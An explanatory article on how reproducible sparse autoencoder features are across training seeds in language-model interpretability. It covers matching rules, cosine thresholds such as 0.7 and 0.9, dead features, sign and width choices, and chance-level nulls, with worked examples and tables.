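# How reproducible are interpretability findings? Match thresholds, matched fractions and the weakness of single-seed claims

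## Features, seeds and how a matched fraction is computed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers try to explain the model's behaviour using patterns in these vectors. A single position in the list, called a neuron, can respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for directions that span many neurons. They commonly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned unit is called a feature or, in some papers, a latent.

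Many interpretability findings come from training one SAE on one layer of a model. A team reads the texts on which a feature is most active, names the feature, and reports that the model "has" a feature for, say, legal citations. This attributes to the model something that a single training run of the SAE produced. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data from different random starting weights. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a written description of the feature predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was paired with in a second run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, but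 the problem was common. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tested, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other run.

The usual check is to train the SAE again with another seed and report the matched fraction, which is the share of one run's features that have a close counterpart in the other. The matched fraction depends on what changed between the two runs and on several choices in how it is calculated.

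### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number for each feature, the feature's activation $z_i$. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's own direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z_i=\sigma(e_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,d_i .$$

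The encoder direction $e_i$ determines which inputs activate feature $i$. The decoder direction $d_i$ is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The offsets $b_i$ and $c$ are also learned. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. The number of features, $m$, is called the width. It is normally larger than the number of entries in $x$, and in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs it is 36 times as large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations of GPT-4.

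Training adjusts all these quantities to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\,S(z),$$

where the first term measures reconstruction error and the second penalises active features, with strength $\lambda$.

Four sparsity rules recur in studies of reproducibility. The oldest sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function) and uses the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, as $S$. This penalty shrinks every activation, including those that should be large. It can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving all activations and doubling all decoder directions. The standard way to prevent this is to hold every decoder direction at length one (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*).

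TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the $n\times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others. After training, it uses a single fixed threshold to select activations instead. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

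Suppose the encoder gives four features the values 5, 3, 1 and −2 before the sparsity rule applies. ReLU leaves 5, 3, 1 and 0. TopK with $k=2$ leaves 5, 3, 0 and 0. JumpReLU with thresholds of 2, 4, 0.5 and 1 leaves 5, 0, 1 and 0. If a second input in the batch has the values 2, 0.5, 0.3 and −1, BatchTopK with $k=2$ keeps the four largest of the eight values, so the first input has three active features and the second has one.

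Papers usually describe the quality of an SAE by two figures, neither of which involves a second run. One is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation vector. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a value of 0.892 for their main TopK SAEs on the small language model GPT-2, so the remaining error amounts to about 11% of the variance. Explained variance is a property of the whole sum, and different sets of directions can add up to equally good reconstructions. Gao and colleagues point to an extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure worth interpreting.

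The other figure is the automatic interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's written explanation of a feature predicts where the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose gave Llama 3.1 70B forty examples of a feature's activity and had it write a short explanation. For the detection score, they gave the same model the explanation and 200 text sequences, and had it sort the 100 on which the feature was active from the 100 on which it was not. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, the model judges whether the feature is active on a highlighted token.

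Early evidence for SAEs relied on scores of this kind. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compared SAE features with those of older decomposition methods and found the SAE features far easier to explain, though the advantage shrank in later layers. A loose explanation can still score highly. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "all instances of stop" scored well under an earlier method because that method gave little weight to false alarms. Even a feature with a good explanation may have no counterpart in another run, as with the Supreme Court feature.

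### What a seed can vary

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. In this literature, "seed" alone mostly refers to the one that sets the SAE's starting weights. But a training pipeline has other sources of randomness, and the claim that agreement between runs supports depends on which sources varied.

Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and showed every SAE the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues also varied only the initialisation, using one data-sampling seed for all their runs. Starting weights matter because the loss has many local minima, and training from different points can end in different ones. A feature that passes this test does not depend on where training began, given the same model, layer, data and training recipe. This is a narrow result, but the claim that "the model has this feature" requires at least this much.

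Accidentally sharing a seed can distort a comparison between SAEs. The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Other researchers had found that features of SAEs on adjacent layers of those models aligned well, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably contributed to that result.

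*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that SAE features are also sensitive to data order, as well as to initialisation and optimiser randomness. A match across data orders supports the claim that the feature does not depend on which texts came early in training. Training code often uses one seed for both the starting weights and the data order, so a paper that reports only "different seeds" doesn't make clear whether both changed or only one.

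A stricter test varies the training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on random subsets of the data with a reference SAE trained on a larger set. Agreement in this test supports a claim about the kind of text, whereas runs on identical data could agree because of quirks in that sample.

All of these comparisons keep the underlying model fixed. Retraining the model gives evidence for the broadest claim, that networks of this design tend to learn the feature. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this in *Convergent Learning*, before SAEs came into use for interpretability. They trained four AlexNet-type image classifiers from different random initialisations. The networks were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and the researchers wanted to know whether they had also learned the same internal units. They couldn't compare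 the angles between directions, because the axes of separately trained networks' activation spaces have no fixed relation to each other. Instead, they correlated the units' activations on the same images.

### From two trained SAEs to one number

When two SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, their feature directions lie in the same space and can be compared by cosine similarity. But the features have no natural order. Reordering them in the same way in the encoder and decoder rearranges the weight matrices without changing what the SAE computes. Feature 12 of one run therefore has no special relation to feature 12 of another, so the comparison has to find which features match.

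1. Take the decoder directions of both runs, $d_1,\dots,d_m$ and $d'_1,\dots,d'_m$, and divide each by its length.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every direction in the first run with every direction in the second, $C_{ij}=d_i\cdot d'_j$. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular ones. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each give a matrix of over a billion entries.
3. Choose a partner for each feature of the first run.
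4. Fix a match threshold $\tau$, usually 0.7 or 0.9, and keep the pairs whose cosine reaches it.
5. Count the kept pairs and divide by the number of features.

Step 3 has two common versions. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature the most similar feature of the other run, so that one feature may serve several. One-to-one matching pairs all features so that none is used twice and the total similarity is as large as possible. With $\pi$ for the pairing, which assigns to each $i$ a different $\pi(i)$, the Hungarian algorithm finds the $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i C_{i\pi(i)}$. The two matched fractions are

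$$F_{\text{near}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j C_{ij}\ge\tau\Big\},\qquad F_{\text{one}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big\{C_{i\pi(i)}\ge\tau\big\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The nearest-neighbour fraction is never the smaller of the two, since a feature's best available cosine is at least as high as the cosine with its assigned partner.

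Many papers skip the threshold and report the average similarity of the matched pairs, the mean matched cosine. Under nearest-neighbour matching its name is mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\mathrm{MMCS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j C_{ij}.$$

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that the field should make consistency between runs a priority, proposed the one-to-one version with absolute values. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), a "dictionary" being the full set of decoder directions of an SAE:

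$$\mathrm{PW\text{-}MCC}=\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|C_{i\pi(i)}\big| .$$

Everything so far uses the decoder alone. Two features can add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction and yet switch on for different inputs, because the encoder decides when a feature is active. Training code commonly starts the encoder and decoder as copies of each other, but they can drift apart. Paulo and Belrose therefore use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7:

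$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i)=\pi_{\text{enc}}(i),\qquad C^{\text{dec}}_{i\pi(i)}>0.7,\qquad C^{\text{enc}}_{i\pi(i)}>0.7 .$$

In their SAEs, features that met one condition usually met the other. The average cosine was 0.72 where the matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports how often the matchings agree separately from the share of features that also pass the threshold.

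The strict rule can greatly lower the shared fraction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports several measures computed on the same SAEs. In one setting, with 1,568 features trained on images of handwritten digits, 48.28% of the features had a nearest neighbour above 0.7 in another run, but the shared fraction under the strict rule was 1.74%. A paper could therefore have reported "about half" or "almost none" from the same training runs. Both the matching rule and the encoder condition changed between the two figures, so the gap cannot be attributed to either alone.

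### A worked example

Four features per run are enough to show how these measures can give different results. The first example is an "even" pair of runs in an eight-dimensional space. The first run's directions lie along the first four axes. Each direction in the second run has a component of 0.69 along the corresponding axis and about 0.72 along a different one of the four unused axes. Every feature then has one partner at a cosine of 0.69 and is perpendicular to all the others.

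In a "split" pair, three features have a partner at a cosine of 0.92 and the fourth is perpendicular to all of the other run's features. The average is $(0.92+0.92+0.92+0)/4=0.69$, the same as in the even pair. At a threshold of 0.7, however, the matched fraction is 0% for the even pair and 75% for the split pair. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 raises the even pair to 100% and leaves the split pair at 75%. A mean matched cosine of 0.69 can therefore occur when every feature returns slightly altered or when most return almost intact and one vanishes, and anyone relying on a particular feature needs to know which happened.

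In a "crowded" pair, the first run has spent two features on something that the second run covers with one. The cosine matrix, with the first run's features as rows, is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.10&0&0\\0.85&0.20&0&0\\0&0&0.92&0\\0&0&0&0.92\end{pmatrix}.$$

Nearest-neighbour matching matches both of the first two rows to the first column, at 0.95 and 0.85, and all four features pass the 0.7 threshold. One-to-one matching can use the first column only once. It can combine 0.95 with 0.20, for a total of 1.15, or 0.10 with 0.85, for a total of 0.95. It takes the larger total, so the second row's feature is matched at 0.20 and fails.

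| Pair of runs | MMCS | PW-MCC | Matched at 0.7, nearest neighbour | Matched at 0.7, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% | 0% |
| Split | 0.69 | 0.69 | 75% | 75% |
| Crowded | 0.91 | 0.75 | 100% | 75% |

Li and colleagues suspected the same arrangement in their image classifiers. One network might cover a family of face patterns with six filters and another with five, so one-to-one matching would pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. Whether the sixth filter reappeared in the other network depends partly on the definition. Nearest-neighbour matching counts it because its direction is close to that of a filter in the other network, but one-to-one matching does not, because that network has no separate equivalent.

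The Hungarian algorithm maximises total similarity and ignores the threshold, so it can report fewer matches than are possible. Suppose feature A has cosines of 0.99 and 0.72 with candidates 1 and 2, and feature B has cosines of 0.71 and 0.50 with the same candidates. The algorithm pairs A with 1 and B with 2, because $0.99+0.50$ is greater than $0.72+0.71$. This gives one match at a threshold of 0.7, while the other pairing would give two.

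On real SAEs such conflicts seem to be rare. Paulo and Belrose found the fraction of shared features essentially unchanged when they replaced the Hungarian algorithm with nearest neighbours. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features accepted by at least one rule were accepted by both. They use nearest neighbours in their main analysis because it takes much less computation and treats each feature separately. For the SAEs tested so far, the choice between the two matchings may therefore matter less than the encoder condition. The evidence comes mostly from TopK SAEs on small language models, and an SAE with many near-duplicate features would behave more like the crowded pair.

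### Dead features, signs and unequal widths

Some features of a trained SAE never or rarely activate. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of features died in their test runs without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their 16-million-feature SAE, which used them. They also cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. Dead features receive little or no training signal, so there is no reason to expect their directions to agree between two runs with different starting weights. If none of the dead features matched, a matched fraction over all features of the Anthropic SAE could not exceed 35%, even if every live feature matched exactly. If both runs had the same starting weights, dead features that had barely moved could inflate the matched fraction instead.

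Papers differ in whether they divide by all features or only by live ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides by all features by default and marks the figures that cover live ones only. Jedryszek and Crook report both, and their results show that counting only live features can raise or lower the shared fraction. With one form of weight penalty, it rose from 12.54% of all features to 22.50% of live ones. With another penalty and a different initialisation, it fell from 3.21% of all features to 0.60% of live ones, so some features that failed the test for being alive must have had counterparts.

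Papers also define "alive" differently. Jedryszek and Crook require a cosine above 0.1 between a feature's own encoder and decoder directions, a condition that does not refer to activity. Gerasimov and colleagues mark a feature as dead during training after 20 consecutive batches without activity, and Barez and colleagues give an activation rate below 0.01% as an example cut-off.

The sign of a cosine matters when two directions are nearly opposite. Suppose one of the three good partners in the split pair has a cosine of −0.92 instead of 0.92. With absolute values, the mean is still 0.69 and the matched fraction is still 75%. With signed cosines, the one-to-one matching excludes the negative pair and ends up with two perpendicular pairs, so the mean drops to 0.46 and the fraction to 50%. Song and colleagues take absolute values, as do Jedryszek and Crook. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs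 on networks that solve physics equations, uses signed cosines.

The signed version is easier to defend for the usual SAEs. Their activations are never negative, so a feature can add its direction but not subtract it, and a feature with the opposite decoder direction moves the reconstruction the opposite way. Song and colleagues ignore sign because their definition treats two directions as equivalent if one is any non-zero multiple of the other, including a negative multiple.

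When two SAEs have different widths, the result depends on which one the count starts from. Suppose one SAE has four features, another has eight, and each of the four has a perfect counterpart among the eight. The nearest-neighbour fraction is 100% counted from the narrow SAE but may be only 50% counted from the wide one. The general formula of Song and colleagues divides by the smaller width, so it gives a score of 1 here and leaves out the four surplus features. *Group-SAE* (2024), which compares SAEs trained on single layers with SAEs trained on groups of layers, therefore specifies the direction of its MMCS, from the baseline SAE to the group SAE. Jedryszek and Crook average over both directions. Direction can matter at equal width too: the crowded pair has an MMCS of 0.91 from the first run to the second and 0.75 from the second to the first. Adding features to the second SAE can raise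 a nearest-neighbour score counted from the first but not lower it, because every feature of the first then has more candidates.

With more than two runs, researchers also have to decide how many of the other runs must contain a match for a feature to count as stable. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* requires a match in all of them, which means two runs in the main experiments and four in a further check. If a feature has an independent 90% chance of a match in each run, it has an 81% chance of matching in both of two runs and a 66% chance of matching in all four. "Stable fractions" from studies with different numbers of seeds are therefore not directly comparable.

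### Where the measures came from

Matching units between separately trained networks is older than SAEs. Li and colleagues compared the two rules, calling them semi-matching (nearest neighbour) and matching (one-to-one). Both rules picked the same partner for most units, but some units at the low end of the ranking had no good partner under either rule. Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only in some training runs.

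According to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), the inventors of MMCS defined it in 2022 to compare a learned dictionary with the true one, which is available when researchers generate the data themselves. Language models come with no true dictionary, so later authors used a second learned dictionary instead. The formula stayed the same, but a high score became evidence that two runs agree rather than evidence that a dictionary is correct, since two runs can agree on the same mistake.

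PW-MCC comes from independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals into their sources, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. These methods cannot determine the sources' order or scale, including whether the scale is positive or negative. The mean correlation coefficient therefore uses absolute correlations between recovered and true signals under the best one-to-one pairing, as *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) explains. Song and colleagues kept the absolute value when they adapted the measure to SAEs, but replaced correlations between signals with cosines between directions.

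That field was also the first to move from comparing a run with the truth to comparing it with another run. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on models whose internal representations are in theory unique, describes training such models on image data from 20 random initialisations and computing the coefficient between the resulting representations, both directly and after fitting a linear map from one to the other. The linear map makes the comparison looser, because two runs can then match even if they use different axes for the same space.

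Later papers use the name "mean correlation coefficient", or its abbreviation MCC, for other formulas. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) defines the mean correlation coefficient with a nearest-neighbour maximum, so several recovered signals can match the same source. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a study of SAEs and related methods on an image model, MCC stands for "mean coefficient correlation". The study pairs features by their decoder directions, and the score is the correlation between the paired features' activations. It calls the average cosine of the paired directions "decoder cosine similarity".

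## How thresholds are chosen and what chance alone would produce

A matched fraction means little unless the reader knows how similar two features had to be to count as matched, and how many would have matched by chance. For SAEs on language models, the similarity produced by chance is usually far below the customary thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9, but when it isn't, the matched fraction can be uninformative.

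### Where 0.7 and 0.9 come from

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture introduced MMCS in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which uses no threshold and reports only averages. They built artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Their SAEs recovered the directions almost completely, even with up to eight times as many features as directions. For a small transformer language model, they instead compared each dictionary with larger ones. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so agreement should peak at the right settings. Agreement was much weaker than on the artificial data. They also doubted the measure because it ignores redundant copies of a feature and because they expected cosine similarity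 to scale badly to larger dictionaries.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which built on that report, sets no match threshold either. It describes the goal as a dictionary in which every network feature has an approximately equal learned counterpart, but does not define "approximately" numerically.

By June 2023, researchers comparing SAEs of different widths on a small transformer were using a threshold of 0.9. As one sign of progress during training, they counted the features whose highest cosine similarity with any feature in a larger dictionary exceeded that value. They gave no reason for choosing 0.9, but the exact value mattered little because the cosines clustered near 0.3 and near 1. A companion analysis separated the two clusters at 0.5.

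A documented reason for using 0.7 comes from a different kind of comparison. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask studied what a wider SAE learns that a narrower one lacks. They took SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, trained on the same layer of GPT-2, and inserted the wider SAE's features into the narrower one, one at a time. Reconstruction error tended to fall if the inserted feature was new to the narrower SAE, and to rise if the narrower SAE already covered the same information, because the sum then counted it twice. Inserted features went from mostly helpful to mostly harmful at a maximum cosine of around 0.7. Bussmann and Leask call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and add that it is close to $\sqrt{2}/2\approx0.707$, the cosine at which two vectors become more aligned than orthogonal.

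Of the 657 features with a cosine at or below 0.7, 628 (96%) lowered the reconstruction error when inserted into the narrower SAE. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 (68%) raised the error and the other 281 lowered it. In this test, a cosine below 0.7 was good evidence that the narrower SAE lacked a feature, but a cosine above 0.7 was much weaker evidence that it already had the feature.

Later papers mostly reused this threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues take it from a 2025 paper by Leask, Bussmann and others that followed this work. Paulo and Belrose require 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. They don't explain why, but they do plot how the shared fraction changes with the threshold. Jedryszek and Crook follow Paulo and Belrose. It is not known whether the insertion test would give the same threshold for two SAEs of equal width that differ only in their seed.

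Paulo and Belrose also give example pairs that seem to support the 0.7 threshold, but they used that threshold to select the pairs. Above 0.7 they looked for pairs in which both features had good explanations, and below it for pairs in which one explanation was good and the other poor. In a pair with a cosine of 0.75, both features respond to percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one feature's description is about place and institution names in legal citations, and the other's is "Punctuation marks". The examples show that such pairs exist, but not that meaning changes at 0.7.

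Factor analysis, which psychologists use to reduce many test scores to a few underlying factors, faced the same problem decades earlier. Each factor has a list of loadings, the weights that connect it to the tests. The usual measure of whether two analyses found the same factor is Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between the two lists. Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge (2006) based their conventions on how practitioners judged the similarity of factors: 0.85 to 0.94 is fair similarity, and factors above 0.95 can be treated as equal. A match at 0.7 would fall below fair by that standard. The two fields are not directly comparable, because a factor may have loadings on only a few dozen tests, and unrelated directions are much more likely to have a high cosine by chance in a few dozen dimensions than in the hundreds or thousands of a language model. Researchers who fitted the threshold for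 SAEs to behaviour arrived at values as far apart as 0.71 and 0.96.

### What a given cosine allows

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees, and 0.9 to 25.8 degrees. If two unit-length feature directions have cosine $c$, a fraction $c^2$ of each one's squared length lies along the other, and the remaining $1-c^2$ is perpendicular to it. The fraction along the other direction is 81% at a cosine of 0.9 but 49% at 0.7, where slightly more than half of the squared length is perpendicular.

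The threshold can determine whether a mixture of features counts as a match. Suppose the first run has two perpendicular features, $a$ and $b$, and the second run has only their even mixture, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The mixture has a cosine of 0.707 with each. At a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching counts both $a$ and $b$ as reproduced, although the second run has no separate feature for either. At 0.9 it counts neither. An even mixture of three perpendicular features has a cosine of only 0.577 with each and fails at both thresholds.

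Features that belong together are rarely perpendicular, which makes broad mixtures easier to match. If $n$ features all have the same cosine $\rho$ with one another, the cosine of their average with each of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

In a comment on their post, Bussmann and Leask describe a weekday feature in their 768-feature SAE that splits into features for individual days in a 49,152-feature SAE. The weekday feature seemed close to the average of the day features. By the formula, a direction exactly at the average of seven such features would match all seven at a threshold of 0.7 if their cosine with one another were at least 0.41. At a threshold of 0.9, that cosine would have to be at least 0.78. A general feature and its special cases can therefore count as the same feature at 0.7 if the special cases are close enough to each other.

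Matching is also not transitive. If two features each have a cosine of $t$ with a third, the cosine between them can be as low as $2t^2-1$, when all three lie in one plane with the third in the middle. That is 0.62 for $t=0.9$ and −0.02 for $t=0.7$. So at a threshold of 0.7, a feature can have matches in two other runs that are perpendicular to each other. To guarantee that all matches of a feature have a cosine of at least 0.7 with one another, the threshold would have to be about 0.92.

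The worst case is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. If the two matches deviate from the feature in unrelated directions, their cosine with each other is about $t^2$, or 0.49 at the 0.7 threshold, so they still would not match each other. Counts over several runs therefore depend on which run is the starting point, and a list of "unique" features pooled from many runs depends on the order in which near-copies are removed. *Beyond SAEs* uses complete-linkage clustering to avoid such chains when finding duplicates within a single dictionary. This method groups features only if every pair in the group reaches the threshold.

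### The best match among random directions

Even when two dictionaries are unrelated, every feature in one has a best match in the other. The average cosine similarity of these matches is the null value for MMCS, which a short calculation can approximate.

Fix one feature and draw a second direction at random in a space of $d$ dimensions. The cosine between them is zero on average. Its variance is $1/d$, because the squared cosines of a direction with $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1 and all axes are alike. For large $d$ the distribution is close to normal, and the probability that the cosine reaches $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, up to a factor that changes slowly. Among $F$ random directions, about $F e^{-dt^2/2}$ should therefore reach $t$. The best of them lies near the value at which this expected number falls to one:

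$$F\,e^{-dt^2/2}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}} .$$

Paulo and Belrose's main SAEs have 32,768 features on a 768-dimensional layer of the language model Pythia 160M, so the formula gives 0.16. This is slightly too high because the formula leaves out the slowly changing factor, which is included in the last column of the table.

| SAE | Dimensions $d$ | Features $F$ | Simple formula | Finer estimate |
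|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PhysSAE*, physics networks | 128 | 512 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 768 | 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 768 | 32,768 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The simple estimate depends much more on the dimension than on the width. Doubling the number of features from 32,768 to 65,536 raises it only from 0.165 to 0.170, whereas cutting the dimension to a quarter would double it. The matching rule also shifts the null slightly. Taking absolute values has about the same effect as doubling the number of candidates, and one-to-one matching lowers the average because each candidate can be matched only once.

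In 768 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of 0.7 or more with a probability of less than one in $10^{100}$. If features were spread evenly over the whole space, a match at 0.7 between two runs could not be an accident, and a threshold of 0.3 would be just as safe against chance. The threshold must therefore be set as high as 0.7 because features with a cosine of 0.3 or 0.5 are related but different.

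Real SAEs have many such pairs. Bussmann and Leask found no counterpart in the 768-feature SAE for a feature that is active on "make sure". The nearest candidate, a feature for words like "suggest", "note" and "report", had a cosine of 0.352. A nearest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.12 by chance, so the two directions have something in common, but the narrower SAE still reconstructed text with "make sure" distinctly worse. Where Paulo and Belrose's encoder and decoder matchings disagreed, the average cosine was 0.33, about twice the chance level for a nearest neighbour. Their Supreme Court feature was matched at a cosine of 0.10, which is lower than the best of 32,768 random directions would typically reach. This can happen because one-to-one matching doesn't always pair a feature with its nearest neighbour.

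### Crowded subspaces

The calculation assumes that directions spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. Features of a related kind may instead share a small subspace, and chance matches inside it can be common. Suppose that each run places 5,000 features in the same 20-dimensional subspace but chooses their directions within it at random. A random pair then reaches 0.7 with a probability of about 2 in 10,000. With 5,000 candidates, the probability that a given feature finds at least one match is

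$$1-(1-0.000206)^{5000}\approx 0.64 .$$

Nearest-neighbour matching would report that 64% of these features came back, although the two runs agree on nothing except the subspace.

| Dimensions of the subspace | A random pair reaches 0.7 | At least one of 5,000 reaches 0.7 | At least one of 5,000 reaches 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8% | nearly 100% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 64% | 0.007% |
| 30 | 0.0006% | 3% | under 0.0001% |
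| 40 | 0.00002% | 0.09% | under 0.0001% |

The choice between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 matters a great deal in 20 dimensions but very little in 40, where chance matches are unlikely at either threshold. Chance matches require even fewer candidates in small families. In five dimensions, 50 random directions give a 96% chance of a match at 0.7. In a plane, four evenly spaced directions match every possible direction at 0.7, because no direction is more than 45 degrees from the nearest of the four.

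How often this happens in practice depends on how real features are arranged. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features that almost never reappeared, which is roughly the number of dimensions their directions spread over. It was 59–65% of the full dimension, compared with 80–81% for features that almost always reappeared. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, 59–65% is about 450 to 500, where the chance level for 16,384 features is only about 0.2. If the features filled that space evenly, almost none would match at 0.7 by chance. But a large group can have a high effective rank and still contain small, tightly packed families, which an average over the group would not reveal.

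*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, a reimplementation of an early SAE study, reports an extreme case. More than half of the SAE's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these rare features had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them were active together. The same direction formed again with other seeds. A nearest-neighbour comparison of encoder directions would therefore match more than half the dictionary because of a single repeated direction. One-to-one matching would not help if the second run had a similar number of copies, since each copy could be paired with a different one. The decoder directions of the rare features did differ, so a comparison that also uses the decoder, as Paulo and Belrose's does, would avoid this problem.

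Random directions spread over the full space make a weak null when real features are crowded along some dimensions. A stricter null draws random directions with the same covariance as the real decoder directions, so they crowd along the same dimensions. It still doesn't reproduce the geometry of small feature families, so each of those families needs its own comparison.

*PhysSAE* found that a shuffled null was too weak for another statistic, the correlation between a feature's activity and a physical quantity. Shuffling the quantity across grid points destroys its smoothness, so the correlation for every smooth quantity easily exceeded the null. The study therefore compares its networks with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. For agreement between seeds, it reports the mean matched cosine alongside the value for two random Gaussian dictionaries of the same size.

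As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their SAE training on activations from a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same. Over a wide range of thresholds, SAEs on the trained model kept a large set of features that almost always reappeared. On the random model, that set collapsed and most features almost never reappeared. Matches at 0.7 therefore depend on the activations and don't come from SAE training alone. But random weights also change how activations are distributed in the space, so this control can't show how many of the trained model's matches come from crowding.

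### Good reconstruction at chance-level similarity

Workshop papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) compared agreement between seeds with a random-dictionary null throughout training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that, with limited training on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the null. If the null were 0.15, for example, the mean cosine would be at most about 0.152. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in the features' activations and functional effects lagged behind. The same abstract appears under the title *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two entries count as one piece of evidence.

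An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when its directions agree with another SAE's no better than random ones would. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) helps explain why. One of its baselines fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains the rest of the SAE. Another lets the directions move only slightly from their random starting points, and a third fixes the activation patterns instead. These baselines reached a reconstruction score of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs, and an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90. A large random dictionary has so many directions that an encoder can learn to build decent reconstructions from them. Two SAEs with different fixed random decoders would, by construction, agree exactly at chance level. We should expect a similar effect early in ordinary training, when the directions have not moved far from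 their random starting points.

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* followed the process for longer. On a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations, the reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The MMCS between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the null of about 0.30. Someone who stopped training once the loss was flat would have concluded that the features were mostly artefacts of the seed. Liu derived the null from the statistics of the largest cosine among random directions, a more exact version of the calculation above, and its predictions were within 0.03% of simulated baselines for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

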